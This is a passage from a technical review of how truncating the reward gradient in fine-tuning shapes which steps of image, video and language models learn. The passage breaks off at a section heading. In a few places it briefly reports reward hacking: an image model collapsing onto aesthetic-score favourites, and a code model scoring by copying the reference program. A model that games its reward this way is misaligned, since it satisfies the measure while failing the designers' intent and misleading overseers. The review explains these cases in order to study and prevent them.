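# Truncated credit assignment in reward fine-tuning: which behaviours get shaped when only late steps receive the reward gradient

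## Reward training and the steps of a generated output

In reward fine-tuning, developers take a generative AI model that has already learned to imitate a large collection of images or texts, let it produce new outputs, score them, and adjust the model so that high scores become more common. The score, or *reward*, may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, a second neural network that predicts which picture people would prefer, or people themselves. The model builds each output in many small steps, but usually only the finished output is scored, so the training method must work out how much each step contributed. Researchers call this *credit assignment*. Many methods simplify it by *truncation*, which cuts off the training signal beyond a chosen number of steps, often so that only the last steps of generation receive it. Truncation may bias which behaviours the model learns,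 and it may or may not leave the model's early decisions unchanged.

### Two step-by-step generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise from the current image, the noise level and the text prompt. The sampling program then removes part of that noise and feeds the slightly cleaner image back into the network. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 steps per image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used text-to-image model. Flow-matching models use much the same loop, but their network predicts the direction in which the image should move. In both kinds of model, the broad layout settles before the detail, according to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala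 and colleagues, 2026).

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives lengths of about 500 tokens for a solution to a simple school problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. In one software-engineering set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 rounds of action and 131,000 tokens per task.

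A *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps that produces one output. *Early steps* are near the noise or the first token, and *late steps* are near the finished output. (Diffusion papers often count their steps down to zero as the noise disappears.) The *horizon* is the number of steps between a decision and the furthest reward that can still influence its training.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and reward hacking

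An *outcome reward* is a single score for the finished output, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a tradeoff between the two. An outcome reward is hard to cheat if the checker is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. Process rewards are denser, but they usually come from a learned model, which can be wrong. Zhang argues that a model that scores steps is itself assigning credit, since it divides the whole trajectory's result among its steps.

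Any reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and *reward hacking* occurs when training raises the reward in ways they did not want. Clark and colleagues trained an image model on the scores of an aesthetics predictor, and it eventually collapsed into producing very similar high-scoring pictures. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write fast programs for graphics chips and had to add strict checks, because a model could score by copying the reference program instead of writing its own. McAllister and colleagues point out a less obvious form, in which a reward for legible lettering can damage the rest of the picture because nothing preserves the unrewarded qualities.

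### The pathwise gradient

To raise the average reward, a training program needs its *gradient*, the direction of change in the network's weights θ that increases the average reward fastest. There are two standard ways to estimate it.

If the reward is a smooth function of the image, the program can differentiate straight through the generation process. This gives the *pathwise gradient*. Number the steps 1 to $T$ in the order the model takes them. Write $x_0$ for the initial noise, $x_i$ for the image after step $i$, and $x_T$ for the finished image. In a simple flow-matching sampler each step is

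$$x_i = x_{i-1} + h_i\, v_\theta(x_{i-1}, i),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network and $h_i$ a fixed number that sets the length of the step. The gradient for one trajectory, in the form that McAllister and colleagues derive, is then a sum with one term per step:

$$\nabla_\theta R(x_T) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i \left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_{i-1}, i)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla R(x_T).$$

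It is easiest to read from the right. $\nabla R(x_T)$ lists how much the reward would rise if each value in the finished image rose a little. The middle factor, $\partial x_T / \partial x_i$, measures how a small change to the image after step $i$ would alter the finished image. By the chain rule it is a product with one factor for every later step:

$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial x_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}.$$

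Multiplying the two carries the reward's derivative back through all the later steps to step $i$. The result has the format of an image and shows which changes at that step would have raised the final reward. The leftmost factor turns this into a change of weights. The chain has one link for each later step, so it has 49 links for the first of 50 steps and none for the last.

Those links are why the method uses so much memory. Each one depends on the network's internal values at that step, and the backward pass can't start until the reward is known, so the computer must store or later recompute those values for every step the derivative will cross. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives memory figures for Stable Diffusion. Ordinary training on one image takes about 20 gigabytes, and the full chain would take about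 a terabyte. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network halved that to 512 gigabytes. Checkpointing, which stores only a few values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, then cut it to 15 gigabytes, with about twice the processing per training step.

So memory limits do not strictly require truncation, at least for an image model of that size, but they are still a strong reason to truncate with larger models. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video model, peak memory rose from 56 to 75 gigabytes when the gradient was computed through four steps instead of one. Computing a pathwise gradient through only a limited number of steps is called *truncated backpropagation through time*, or truncated BPTT. It generally introduces *gradient bias*, meaning that the average of the computed gradient differs from the true gradient, and more samples do not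 remove the difference.

### The policy gradient

The other estimator never differentiates the reward. It makes the choices that preceded a high reward more likely and those that preceded a low reward less likely. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ (the prompt and whatever exists of the output so far) and $a_t$ for the choice made there. The *policy gradient* is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A_t\right].$$

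Here $p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to its choice, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over trajectories, and $A_t$ is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the choice was than expected. In the simplest version, the reward itself replaces $A_t$. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a two-line derivation using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the derivative of an average into another average that samples can estimate. The sum over steps appears because the probability of a trajectory is a product of step probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

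For a language model, $a_t$ is the next token. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) defines $a_t$ for a diffusion model as the next, slightly cleaner image. Its sampler adds fresh random noise at every step, so each new image is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean the network sets. If the finished image scores well, the update moves the mean at each step towards the image sampled at that step.

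Memory works out differently because each term involves only the network's own computation at one step. The program treats the recorded state and choice as plain data and the advantage as a plain number. It can therefore compute the term for one denoising step, add it to a running total, discard the internal values and go on to the next. McAllister and colleagues, whose method shares this property, collected 34,560 denoising steps in each round of training and fed them through the network 216 at a time. (Language-model training does usually process a whole text at once, for speed, and its memory use grows with the length of the text. But no derivative passes through the drawn tokens.)

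*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) summarises the usual view that the policy-gradient estimator works for both continuous and discrete choices and is unbiased under suitable conditions, but can have high variance. Schulman and colleagues add that this variance tends to grow with the number of sampled dimensions, and that the pathwise estimator also has high variance when the reward responds erratically to small changes. The ordinary pathwise gradient also needs a reward that changes continuously with the weights. Sampling tokens breaks this condition because a tiny change in the weights either leaves the sampled token unchanged or replaces it with another. Work on truncation therefore mostly uses pathwise methods for image and video models and policy gradients for language models.

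How finely a policy gradient assigns credit depends on the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and the program compares the scores. Suppose the model answers eight times and gets two right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of a correct answer receives an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. Because the first token of an answer gets as much credit as the last, the credit is coarse but not truncated. In the paper's variant with process rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones.

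Other methods train a *critic*, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished output. When the prediction rises sharply after a step, that step gets the credit.

### Two meanings of a shorter horizon

"Shortening the horizon" can mean updating only some of the steps or limiting how far ahead each step's credit estimate extends. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates these in a common framework for image models, with one quantity for how far ahead each step's estimate extends and another for how strongly the reward changes that step. The distinction can matter, for example, in a generator with ten steps and a limit of three.

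| | One reward, after step 10 | A reward after every step |
|---|---|---|
| Update only steps 8–10, with no limit on looking ahead | Steps 8–10 learn from the final reward; steps 1–7 get nothing | Steps 8–10 learn from the rewards still to come; steps 1–7 get nothing |
| Update every step, but count only the next three rewards | Steps 8–10 learn from the final reward; steps 1–7 get nothing | Every step learns; step 1 learns only from rewards 1–3 |

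When the only reward comes at the end, training only the last few steps is equivalent to crediting each step only with rewards that soon follow it, because the early steps receive no reward signal either way. DRaFT-K, the method of Clark and colleagues that backpropagates the reward gradient through only the last K denoising steps, fits either description. The two restrictions differ when every step has a reward. Under the second, early steps still train, but only on the rewards that soon follow them. If step 9 is too late to count towards step 1, training discourages a choice at step 1 that slightly lowers the immediate reward but raises the reward at step 9.

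Baronio and colleagues faced this problem when training a model to write chip programs. The model writes a program, receives test results and tries again over several turns, and each turn gets a score for correctness and speed. When they credited each turn with only its own score, training failed to reward poor early attempts that led to fast programs later. Giving every turn the best score in the trajectory ignored what each turn had contributed. They settled on crediting each turn with its own score plus all later scores, with each later score multiplied by 0.4 for every turn of delay. A score three turns ahead therefore counts for 0.4³, or about 6%, of its value.

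A forecast can replace a reward that has not arrived yet, which makes the categories in the left-hand column of the table less distinct. In a task with one final reward, an early step may still get a signal from a critic that predicts the reward. The image method ReFL does something similar without a critic. It stops at a randomly chosen step, has the network predict the clean image in a single jump, and scores that prediction. In such cases the early step receives credit, and the quality of that credit depends on the forecast.

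### How methods truncate

The crudest way to limit which steps receive the gradient is the *stop-gradient*, which passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when the program computes derivatives. A stop-gradient on the image itself blocks the gradient from reaching any earlier step. Clark and colleagues show that a single algorithm covers full backpropagation, DRaFT-K and ReFL, which differ mainly in where the stop-gradient goes.

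*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) blocks the gradient only at the network's input, a technique from a method named Deep Reward Tuning. A denoising step computes the next image partly by rescaling the current one and partly from the network's prediction. When the derivative through the prediction is blocked, each step in the chain of derivatives becomes multiplication by a number. Credit can then reach an early step with little computation, but it leaves out how the network's later predictions would have responded to a change there. Counting the steps that receive a gradient would not reveal this omission.

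A *loss mask* multiplies the training signal of chosen steps by zero and works with either kind of gradient. It need not favour late steps. *MotionRFT* (2026), which fine-tunes models that generate human movement from text, updates a window of ten steps out of 50. The window slides from the noisiest steps to the cleanest during the first 40% of training and then stays on the last ten.

The remaining methods limit how much later rewards count towards an earlier step's credit. *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay, so the signal fades gradually instead of being cut off, as it would be with a stop-gradient. In methods with a critic, a setting called *lambda* controls how fast the weight of later prediction errors falls in a step's advantage. When lambda is below 1, early steps depend more on the critic's forecasts and less on the final reward. *Step-only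 rewards* are the extreme case, in which each step is credited only with its own score. *MONA* (2025) uses them to guard against reward hacking that unfolds over several steps, and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful each action looks for the future.

### Shared weights

A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. The pathwise formula therefore adds the terms from all steps into a single update. Because the weights are shared, an update computed from the last step alone also changes the weights used for the first step of the next output.

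An early step can therefore receive full credit for the final reward while the model's behaviour at that step hardly changes, for instance where a language model already gives one token nearly all the probability. The behaviour can also change at a step that receives no credit. The training algorithm determines which steps receive credit, but finding out which behaviours changed requires measurements on the trained model.

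Clark and colleagues observed this last case. They trained a model through its final denoising step only, then generated images with the fine-tuned weights for the last 50, 30, 10 or 2 steps and the original weights for any earlier steps. They found that the adaptation was not confined to the end of the process. In the reverse test, using the fine-tuned weights in the early steps and the original ones afterwards also made a difference. Training had therefore changed the model's behaviour at the first 49 steps, but only as a by-product of weight changes selected for their effect at the last step. Because the network also receives the noise level as an input, it could in principle learn to behave differently late in the process while keeping its original behaviour early on. How much a late update changes the earlier steps, and whether that change is useful, can vary with the model and the reward.

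## Theory: what a truncated gradient leaves out

A late-step update also changes the weights that earlier steps use. Whether that helps depends on the part of the gradient that truncation removes. Most of the theory comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. They use the same weights at every step, as image generators do, so much of the mathematics also applies to pathwise gradients.

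### The missing terms

Let $x_t$ be the state after step $t$, and let $\ell_t$ be a loss at that step (a reward is a loss with its sign flipped). Write $J_t = \partial x_t / \partial x_{t-1}$ for the link between neighbouring states and $g_t = \partial \ell_t / \partial x_t$ for the direct effect of a state on its own loss. To train the weights used at step $t$, the program needs a credit signal $\delta_t$ that collects the effect of $x_t$ on every loss from then on. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, give the standard calculation, which starts at the end and works backwards:

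$$\delta_T = g_T, \qquad \delta_t = g_t + J_{t+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{t+1}.$$

The full gradient is the sum over steps of $(\partial x_t/\partial\theta)^{\top}\delta_t$, where the derivative holds the previous state fixed. Truncated BPTT divides the sequence into segments of $L$ steps. At the last step of each segment it drops the second term and sets $\delta_t = g_t$. With four steps and segments of two, the credit signals are:

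| Step | Full | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g_1 + J_2^{\top}g_2 + J_2^{\top}J_3^{\top}g_3 + J_2^{\top}J_3^{\top}J_4^{\top}g_4$ | $g_1 + J_2^{\top}g_2$ |
| 2 | $g_2 + J_3^{\top}g_3 + J_3^{\top}J_4^{\top}g_4$ | $g_2$ |
| 3 | $g_3 + J_4^{\top}g_4$ | $g_3 + J_4^{\top}g_4$ |
| 4 | $g_4$ | $g_4$ |

Truncation removes every term that crosses the boundary between steps 2 and 3. If the only reward comes at the end, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are zero, so steps 1 and 2 receive no gradient, while steps 3 and 4 still receive the exact gradient. DRaFT-K works this way.

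Truncation leaves the forward computation unchanged, so later steps still receive the state from earlier steps and can learn to use whatever information it contains. But training no longer pushes the earlier steps to leave useful information there. The missing gradient terms are always delayed effects, so the error is systematic. The truncated gradient is too small when a weight's delayed effects agree with its immediate ones, and it can point in the wrong direction when they disagree.

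### Influence balancing

Tallec and Ollivier built a small problem to show this, with 23 units in a row. At every step, each unit keeps half of its own value and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's. The update then adds a single adjustable number θ to the ten leftmost units and subtracts it from the other 13. The loss is half the squared distance between the leftmost unit and 1. Tallec and Ollivier compare the problem to choosing the daily dose of a drug whose effect changes with time.

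With θ fixed, the row settles so that each of the first ten units exceeds its right-hand neighbour by 2θ and each of the other 13 falls short of its neighbour by 2θ (treating the value beyond the end of the row as zero). The leftmost unit therefore settles at 2(10 − 13)θ = −6θ, and θ must fall to −1/6 to bring it to 1. But the first effects of θ on the leftmost unit are all positive, because the nearest negative signal must travel ten places, which takes about 20 steps on average.

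Now cut the sequence into segments. A loss that occurs $m$ steps into a segment registers only what θ has done during those $m$ steps. For the first ten steps that influence is simply $+m$. It stays positive for about 40 steps and only then falls towards −6. If the error is roughly constant over the segment, the average influence comes out as follows:

| Segment length | Estimated influence of θ | True influence |
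|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.5 | −6 |
| 100 | +0.6 | −6 |
| 200 | −2.7 | −6 |

At truncation lengths of 10 and 100, the gradient estimate has the wrong sign, so training raises θ when it should lower it. The leftmost unit moves further from its target, the error grows, and the next update is larger. A smaller learning rate does not help, because the steps still go in the wrong direction. In Tallec and Ollivier's runs, training diverged at both lengths and eventually converged at 200.

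A segment of 100 steps is too short, even though a signal crosses the whole row in about 46, because losses near the start of a segment reach back only a few steps, however long the segment is. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019) point out in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* that this common way of cutting gives too much weight to short delays. They run the backward pass over 2K steps and count only the last K losses, so that each loss reaches back at least K steps. In the 23-unit problem, that rule with K = 100 would give almost exactly −6.

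### How much bias training can tolerate

A wrong sign is easy to define for one number, but for a network with many weights, Aicher and colleagues use the *relative bias* $b$, the length of the error in the average gradient estimate divided by the length of the true gradient. When $b$ is below 1, the average estimate is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, so a small enough step along it still reduces the loss.

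Their convergence theorem makes this precise. It assumes that $b$ stays below 1 throughout training, that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights and that the sampling noise is bounded. The theorem then limits how large the smallest squared gradient met during $N$ updates can be, and the limit is $1/(1-b)$ times the one for unbiased estimates. It shrinks with the square root of $N$. A relative bias of 0.5 therefore doubles the limit, and making up for that takes four times as many updates. At 0.9 it takes a hundred times as many. At 1 or above there is no guarantee at all. (Even below 1, the theorem promises only a point where the true gradient is nearly zero, which need not be the best point.)

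The influence-balancing figures are consistent with this. The relative bias falls from about 1.9 with 10-step segments to 1.1 with 100-step segments and 0.55 with 200-step segments, and only training with 200-step segments converged.

A longer truncation reduces the bias reliably only if distant effects fade. Let $\phi_k$ be the size of the derivative of a loss with respect to the state $k$ steps earlier. Aicher and colleagues assume that, beyond some distance τ, its average shrinks by at least a constant factor β < 1 with every further step back:

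$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_{k+1}] \le \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_k] \quad \text{for all } k \ge \tau.$$

They also assume a limit $M$ on how strongly the weights can affect a single step. Cutting after $K \ge \tau$ steps then produces a bias of at most

$$M\;\mathbb{E}[\phi_\tau]\;\frac{\beta^{K-\tau}}{1-\beta}.$$

With β = 0.9, every 22 extra steps shrink this bound about tenfold. The condition applies to the average, so single sequences may break it, which makes it weaker than the requirement in earlier theories that every step shrink differences. Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, extend the analysis to segments that also start from the wrong state, as when a program trains on an excerpt without first running the model on the preceding steps. Under a similar decay condition, they prove that the error in a step's contribution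 falls exponentially with its distance from both ends of the segment. Image fine-tuning normally generates the whole trajectory, so only the backward error arises.

Aicher and colleagues tested their theory on a copying task, in which a network reads ten symbols and then reproduces them. With a truncation of 5 steps, the network never learned to copy accurately, and with 30 steps it learned slowly. Their adaptive method periodically estimates β and picks the shortest truncation that keeps the relative bias under a chosen limit. It used short truncations at first and longer ones later, because the network's gradients began to reach further back as it learned to remember. With a fixed truncation, the relative bias started low and then rose, so a check on the starting model could understate the bias that develops during training. On two standard text collections, the adaptive method did about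 as well as the best fixed lengths. It worked less well for networks with large states and no regularization, where the estimate of β was often near or above 1 and the method then required impractically long truncations.

A small bias in this sense means that the truncated gradient is close to the full one, not that the early steps are unimportant. In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned diffusion models that generate human movement from text, and measured the links between steps during training. The links shrank towards zero, and so did their product, which multiplies the early steps' terms in the gradient. The full gradient therefore hardly trained the early steps either, although Tan and colleagues argue that those steps may matter more than the late ones. Their method applies a reward to the half-finished movement at every step and puts a stop-gradient between steps.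 It improved the match between text and movement by 8.2% more than backpropagation through all 50 steps did. The method requires a reward model that can judge noisy movements, and Tan and colleagues note that noisy images are harder to interpret.

### Four outcomes in a two-step generator

The possible results of last-step training already appear in a generator with two steps:

$$x_1 = a\,e, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + l.$$

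Here $e$ is the weight of the early step, $l$ is the weight of the late step, and $a$ is a fixed number that sets how $e$ affects the output. The target is $x_2 = 1$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_2-1)^2$, and all weights start at 0. Full training changes $e$ in proportion to $a(1-x_2)$ and $l$ in proportion to $(1-x_2)$. Last-step training treats $x_1$ as a constant, so it keeps only the update to $l$. When the two steps share one weight $w$, $e = l = w$.

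| Outcome | Set-up | Full training ends at | Last-step training ends at | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Separate weights, $a=-2$ | $e=-0.4$, $l=0.2$, $x_2=1$ | $e=0$, $l=1$, $x_2=1$ | 0.89 |
| Carry-over | Shared weight, $a=2$ | $w=1/3$, $x_2=1$ | $w=1/3$, $x_2=1$ | 0.67 |
| Reversal | Shared weight, $a=-2$ | $w=-1$, $x_2=1$ | Diverges | 2 |
| Stall | Separate weights, $a=-2$, $l$ at most 0.2 | $e=-0.4$, $l=0.2$, $x_2=1$ | $e=0$, $l=0.2$, $x_2=0.2$ | 1 once $l$ reaches its cap |

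In *substitution*, the late step produces output that the early step would mostly have produced under full training. Under the full gradient, $e$ falls twice as much as $l$ rises, so the early step supplies 0.8 of the output and the late step 0.2. Under the truncated gradient, the late step supplies all of it. Both models hit the target and earn the same reward, so a plot of the final reward would not distinguish them, but the intermediate state $x_1$ is 0.8 under the full gradient and 0 under the truncated one.

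*Carry-over* requires the early and late steps to share a weight. The output is $3w$, so its true derivative is 3. The truncated derivative includes only the late step's contribution, so it is 1. It has the correct sign, and training reaches the same weight, but more slowly at a given learning rate. After training, the early step supplies two thirds of the output even though it received no credit.

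*Reversal* differs only in the sign of $a$. The output is now $-2w + w = -w$, so $w$ must fall to −1. The truncated gradient still uses a derivative of +1, so it raises $w$. With a learning rate η, each update multiplies the error by $1+\eta$. At η = 0.1 the error passes 100 within 50 updates, and a smaller η only delays this. In general the output is $(a+1)w$, so the truncated gradient has the right sign when $a$ is above −1 and the wrong sign when it is below. For a reversal, the early step must oppose the late one and have the larger effect, as the delayed effects do in influence balancing.

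A *stall* happens when the late step cannot reach the target alone. Last-step training pushes $l$ to its cap of 0.2 and stops with an error of 0.8, while $e$ receives no gradient. Full training reaches the target without a larger $l$. The cap stands for anything a late step cannot change. In an image generator, this might be the layout of a scene, if the last denoising steps can only alter details.

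Real diffusion models share weights across steps but can respond differently to different noise levels, so their behaviour falls somewhere between the separate-weights and shared-weights cases. One training run might therefore show carry-over for one property of the images and a stall for another.

### Leaving out a kind of decision

A gradient can also miss part of the reward signal even when it includes every step. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that start with a fully masked text and fill it in over several rounds. In each round the model proposes a token for every masked position, and the program keeps some proposals, usually the ones the model is most confident in, and masks the rest again. The order in which positions are filled therefore depends on the model's weights, but earlier policy-gradient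 methods trained only the choice of tokens.

Raajesh and colleagues prove that this omission can hide an improvement completely. Their example has two positions and two possible tokens, *a* and *b*, and the reward is 1 if the first position ends up with *a*. Let $q$ be the probability that the program fills the second position first. Let $u$ be the chance of getting *a* in the first position when the program fills it first, and $v$ the chance when it fills it second. The expected reward is

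$$(1-q)\,u + q\,v.$$

One weight controls the model's prediction for the second position while both positions are masked. The token in that position never affects the reward, so the updates in favour of *a* and *b* cancel on average, and the token-only gradient for this weight is exactly zero for all values of the weights. But the same weight also sets the model's confidence about the second position, and therefore $q$. If $u$ is greater than $v$, lowering that confidence raises the reward, because the program then fills the first position first more often.

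For example, suppose $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$, and the program draws the position at random with a moderate preference for confident predictions (a temperature of 0.5 in the paper's formula). Lowering the confidence about the second token from 95% to 50% cuts $q$ from about 0.52 to 0.31. This raises the expected reward from 0.69 to 0.78, but the token-only gradient does not push the model toward this change. A longer horizon would not help, since both steps are already in the calculation.

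The example is artificial, and in a large network other updates would probably move such a weight by accident, but the omission seems to matter in practice. Raajesh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on both kinds of decision and reached 81.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 128-token answers. A method that ignored the masking decisions reached 78.0%. On the harder MATH500, the scores were 37.4% and 33.1%. Some of the gain may come from another change, because their method also draws positions at random instead of always taking the most confident ones.

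### Objectives with a short horizon

Even an exact gradient favours quick gains if the objective itself covers only a short horizon. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren et al., 2018) studies this in programs that tune a network's learning rate while it trains. These programs adjust the rate to reduce the loss some number of updates later. To save compute, that number is usually far smaller than the number of updates in a real training run.

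Their model problem is a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The program sees only a noisy version of the bowl, with the bottom displaced at random at each update. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\left(\theta_i^2 + \sigma_i^2\right),$$

where $h_i$ is the steepness of direction $i$, $\theta_i$ the distance from the true bottom and $\sigma_i$ the size of the random displacement. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce about in the steep directions. Lowering the rate calms the bouncing and reduces the loss at once, but it nearly halts progress along the shallow directions, where most of the long-term improvement lies.

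For a single steep direction with $h = 1$, starting far from the minimum, Wu and colleagues' formula for the learning rate that most reduces the next loss gives approximately 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Over 250 updates, those rates would cover about 6% of the distance to the minimum along a second direction a hundred times flatter. A constant rate of 1 would cover about 92%, and a few smaller steps at the end could then remove most of the bouncing.

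In a test by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 directions and 250 updates, the schedule optimized for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. Choosing the best rate for only the next update ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed settings. This effect requires both noise and uneven steepness across directions. Without noise, the one-step choice matched the long-horizon schedule, and Wu and colleagues proved that it is also optimal for simple gradient descent when all directions are alike.

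The bias was just as visible in small neural networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a learning-rate schedule chosen by its results after 100 updates left a training loss after 20,000 updates more than a thousand times higher than a schedule chosen by its results after 20,000. When a program adjusted the rate during training based on results five updates ahead, the rate quickly fell to a very small value, both on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the noise by using the same batch of data for all five updates instead made the rate so high that training became unstable.

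Tuning with a short horizon can still be better than not tuning at all. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) adjusted learning rates and similar settings every ten batches while looking only five updates back. They acknowledge the risk of short-horizon bias, but their method improved on randomly chosen starting settings. Wu and colleagues compared short horizons with long ones and with careful manual tuning, so the two findings are compatible.

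The same conflict can arise in reward fine-tuning when a method credits each step only with rewards that come soon after it. Computing the gradient more accurately would not remove the conflict.

### Random cuts and their cost

Tallec and Ollivier remove truncation bias exactly by making the cuts at random. At each boundary between steps, the program cuts the backward pass with some probability $c$. If it does not cut, it multiplies the credit signal that crosses the boundary by $1/(1-c)$. The signal is then zero with probability $c$ and $1/(1-c)$ times its normal size otherwise. Its average is its normal size, so the average gradient equals the full one. This works for any cutting probabilities below 1.

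Random truncation with reweighting increases the variance of the gradient estimate. With $c = 0.1$, the average segment is ten steps long. A signal crosses 22 boundaries about one time in ten, and is then weighted by about 10. Across 50 boundaries, the weight is about 194. Most updates therefore omit the slow effects, while a few greatly magnify them. To limit this, Tallec and Ollivier make a cut less likely the longer the current segment is, so that the weights grow as a power of the length rather than exponentially.

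The correction was decisive on the influence-balancing problem, where short and long effects conflict. All five runs with random cuts converged, with segments averaging 16 steps. Fixed segments of 200 steps converged faster in the end, because random cuts add noise to a problem that otherwise has none. The correction made little difference on a more realistic task, predicting the next character of English text. Random cuts scored 1.40 bits per character on test data, and fixed segments of 50 steps scored 1.43 (lower is better).

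*PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) applies the same weighting to policy gradients for language models. It draws a random cut-off for each answer, updates only on the tokens before it, and divides each token's term by the probability of keeping that token. A token kept a quarter of the time therefore counts four times as much when it is kept. The method keeps early tokens and drops late ones, the reverse of DRaFT-K, so without the weights it would favour early decisions. Hwang and Kim chose to keep the early tokens because, on mathematics problems, the first part of an answer often determines whether the whole will be correct. They set the cut-off probabilities to limit the added variance within a computing budget, and report accuracy comparable to full updates with much less computation and memory.

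Another correction comes from work on *learned optimizers*, small networks trained to update the weights of other networks. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) explains that persistent evolution strategies (PES) adds random noise to the optimizer's weights in every segment and observes how the loss responds. It credits each response to the sum of all the noise so far, including noise from earlier segments, so delayed effects still count. But that sum grows with every segment, which makes the estimate noisier. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) reports a long task on which ordinary evolution strategies failed because of truncation bias and PES performed poorly because of its high variance.

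Huang and colleagues also identify a bias that an unbiased gradient does not remove. Training runs usually restart from a random initial network, so the learned optimizer is trained far more on the beginning of a run than on the later part, where it tends to fail. They save the state with the lowest loss in each run and often resume from there. Frequent resuming alone made the gradients so noisy that training became unstable, so they stabilized it by first training the learned optimizer to imitate a standard one.

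### When the exact gradient is worse

Backpropagating through a long chain of steps can also cause problems, because the gradient may vanish or explode. If each of the 49 links between the first and last of 50 denoising steps multiplied the gradient by 1.1, the product would be about 107, while a factor of 0.9 would give about 0.006. Real links are matrices, which can stretch some directions while shrinking others. When the product vanishes, early steps receive almost no training. When it explodes, the gradient may be exact but still useless, since it is accurate only very close to the current weights and varies wildly between samples.

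*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) describes training a controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by backpropagating through 400 steps of the simulation. The full gradient never produced a useful controller, even after an extensive search over training settings. With truncated gradients, the robot learned to walk, but only within a narrow range of truncation lengths. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) studied networks that learn to simulate physical systems. It found that blocking the gradient between steps made the gradient less accurate as the simulations grew longer, while passing it through many steps could make it explode. The time a system takes to become chaotic gives a rough guide to how many steps the gradient can safely pass through.

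The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) goes further and calls the bias of truncation desirable because it favours simpler and more stable models. That is reasonable when short-term effects point in roughly the right direction. They do not in influence balancing, where the truncated gradient was the unstable one.

The same dilemma arises with image generators. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) and *ShortFT* (2025) both cite exploding gradients as a reason existing methods avoid backpropagating through the full chain, and Clark and colleagues measured this growth in DRaFT. *ShortFT* also states that truncation causes gradient errors that make training unstable. Its method replaces most of the chain with a faster model that needs only a few steps, and backpropagates through all of them. *Stitched Value Model* stops generation at a random step and uses a trained network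 to predict the final reward from the noisy image, which keeps the chain short and still gives early steps a signal.

The error in a gradient estimate also depends on which step of the trajectory it applies to. Lee and colleagues find that methods which differentiate the reward of a predicted clean image have low variance but a severe bias at early steps, when the image is still mostly noise. Estimates that use only the reward's value, as policy gradients do, are unbiased but become noisier towards the end. When Lee and colleagues redesigned four methods to account for these differences, rewards rose faster. For the methods that differentiate the reward, they scored finished images instead of predicted ones and strengthened the updates at early steps.

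## Experiments on image and video generators: how many late steps to train

In theory, a gradient through only a few late steps is biased and one through many steps can explode, so the best cut-off depends on the model and the reward. The two clearest experiments that varied the number of steps seem to disagree. An image model learned much better from a gradient through a few late steps than from one through all 50, while a video model kept improving as the number of late steps receiving the gradient rose from one to four.

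### DRaFT-K, ReFL and the low-variance variant

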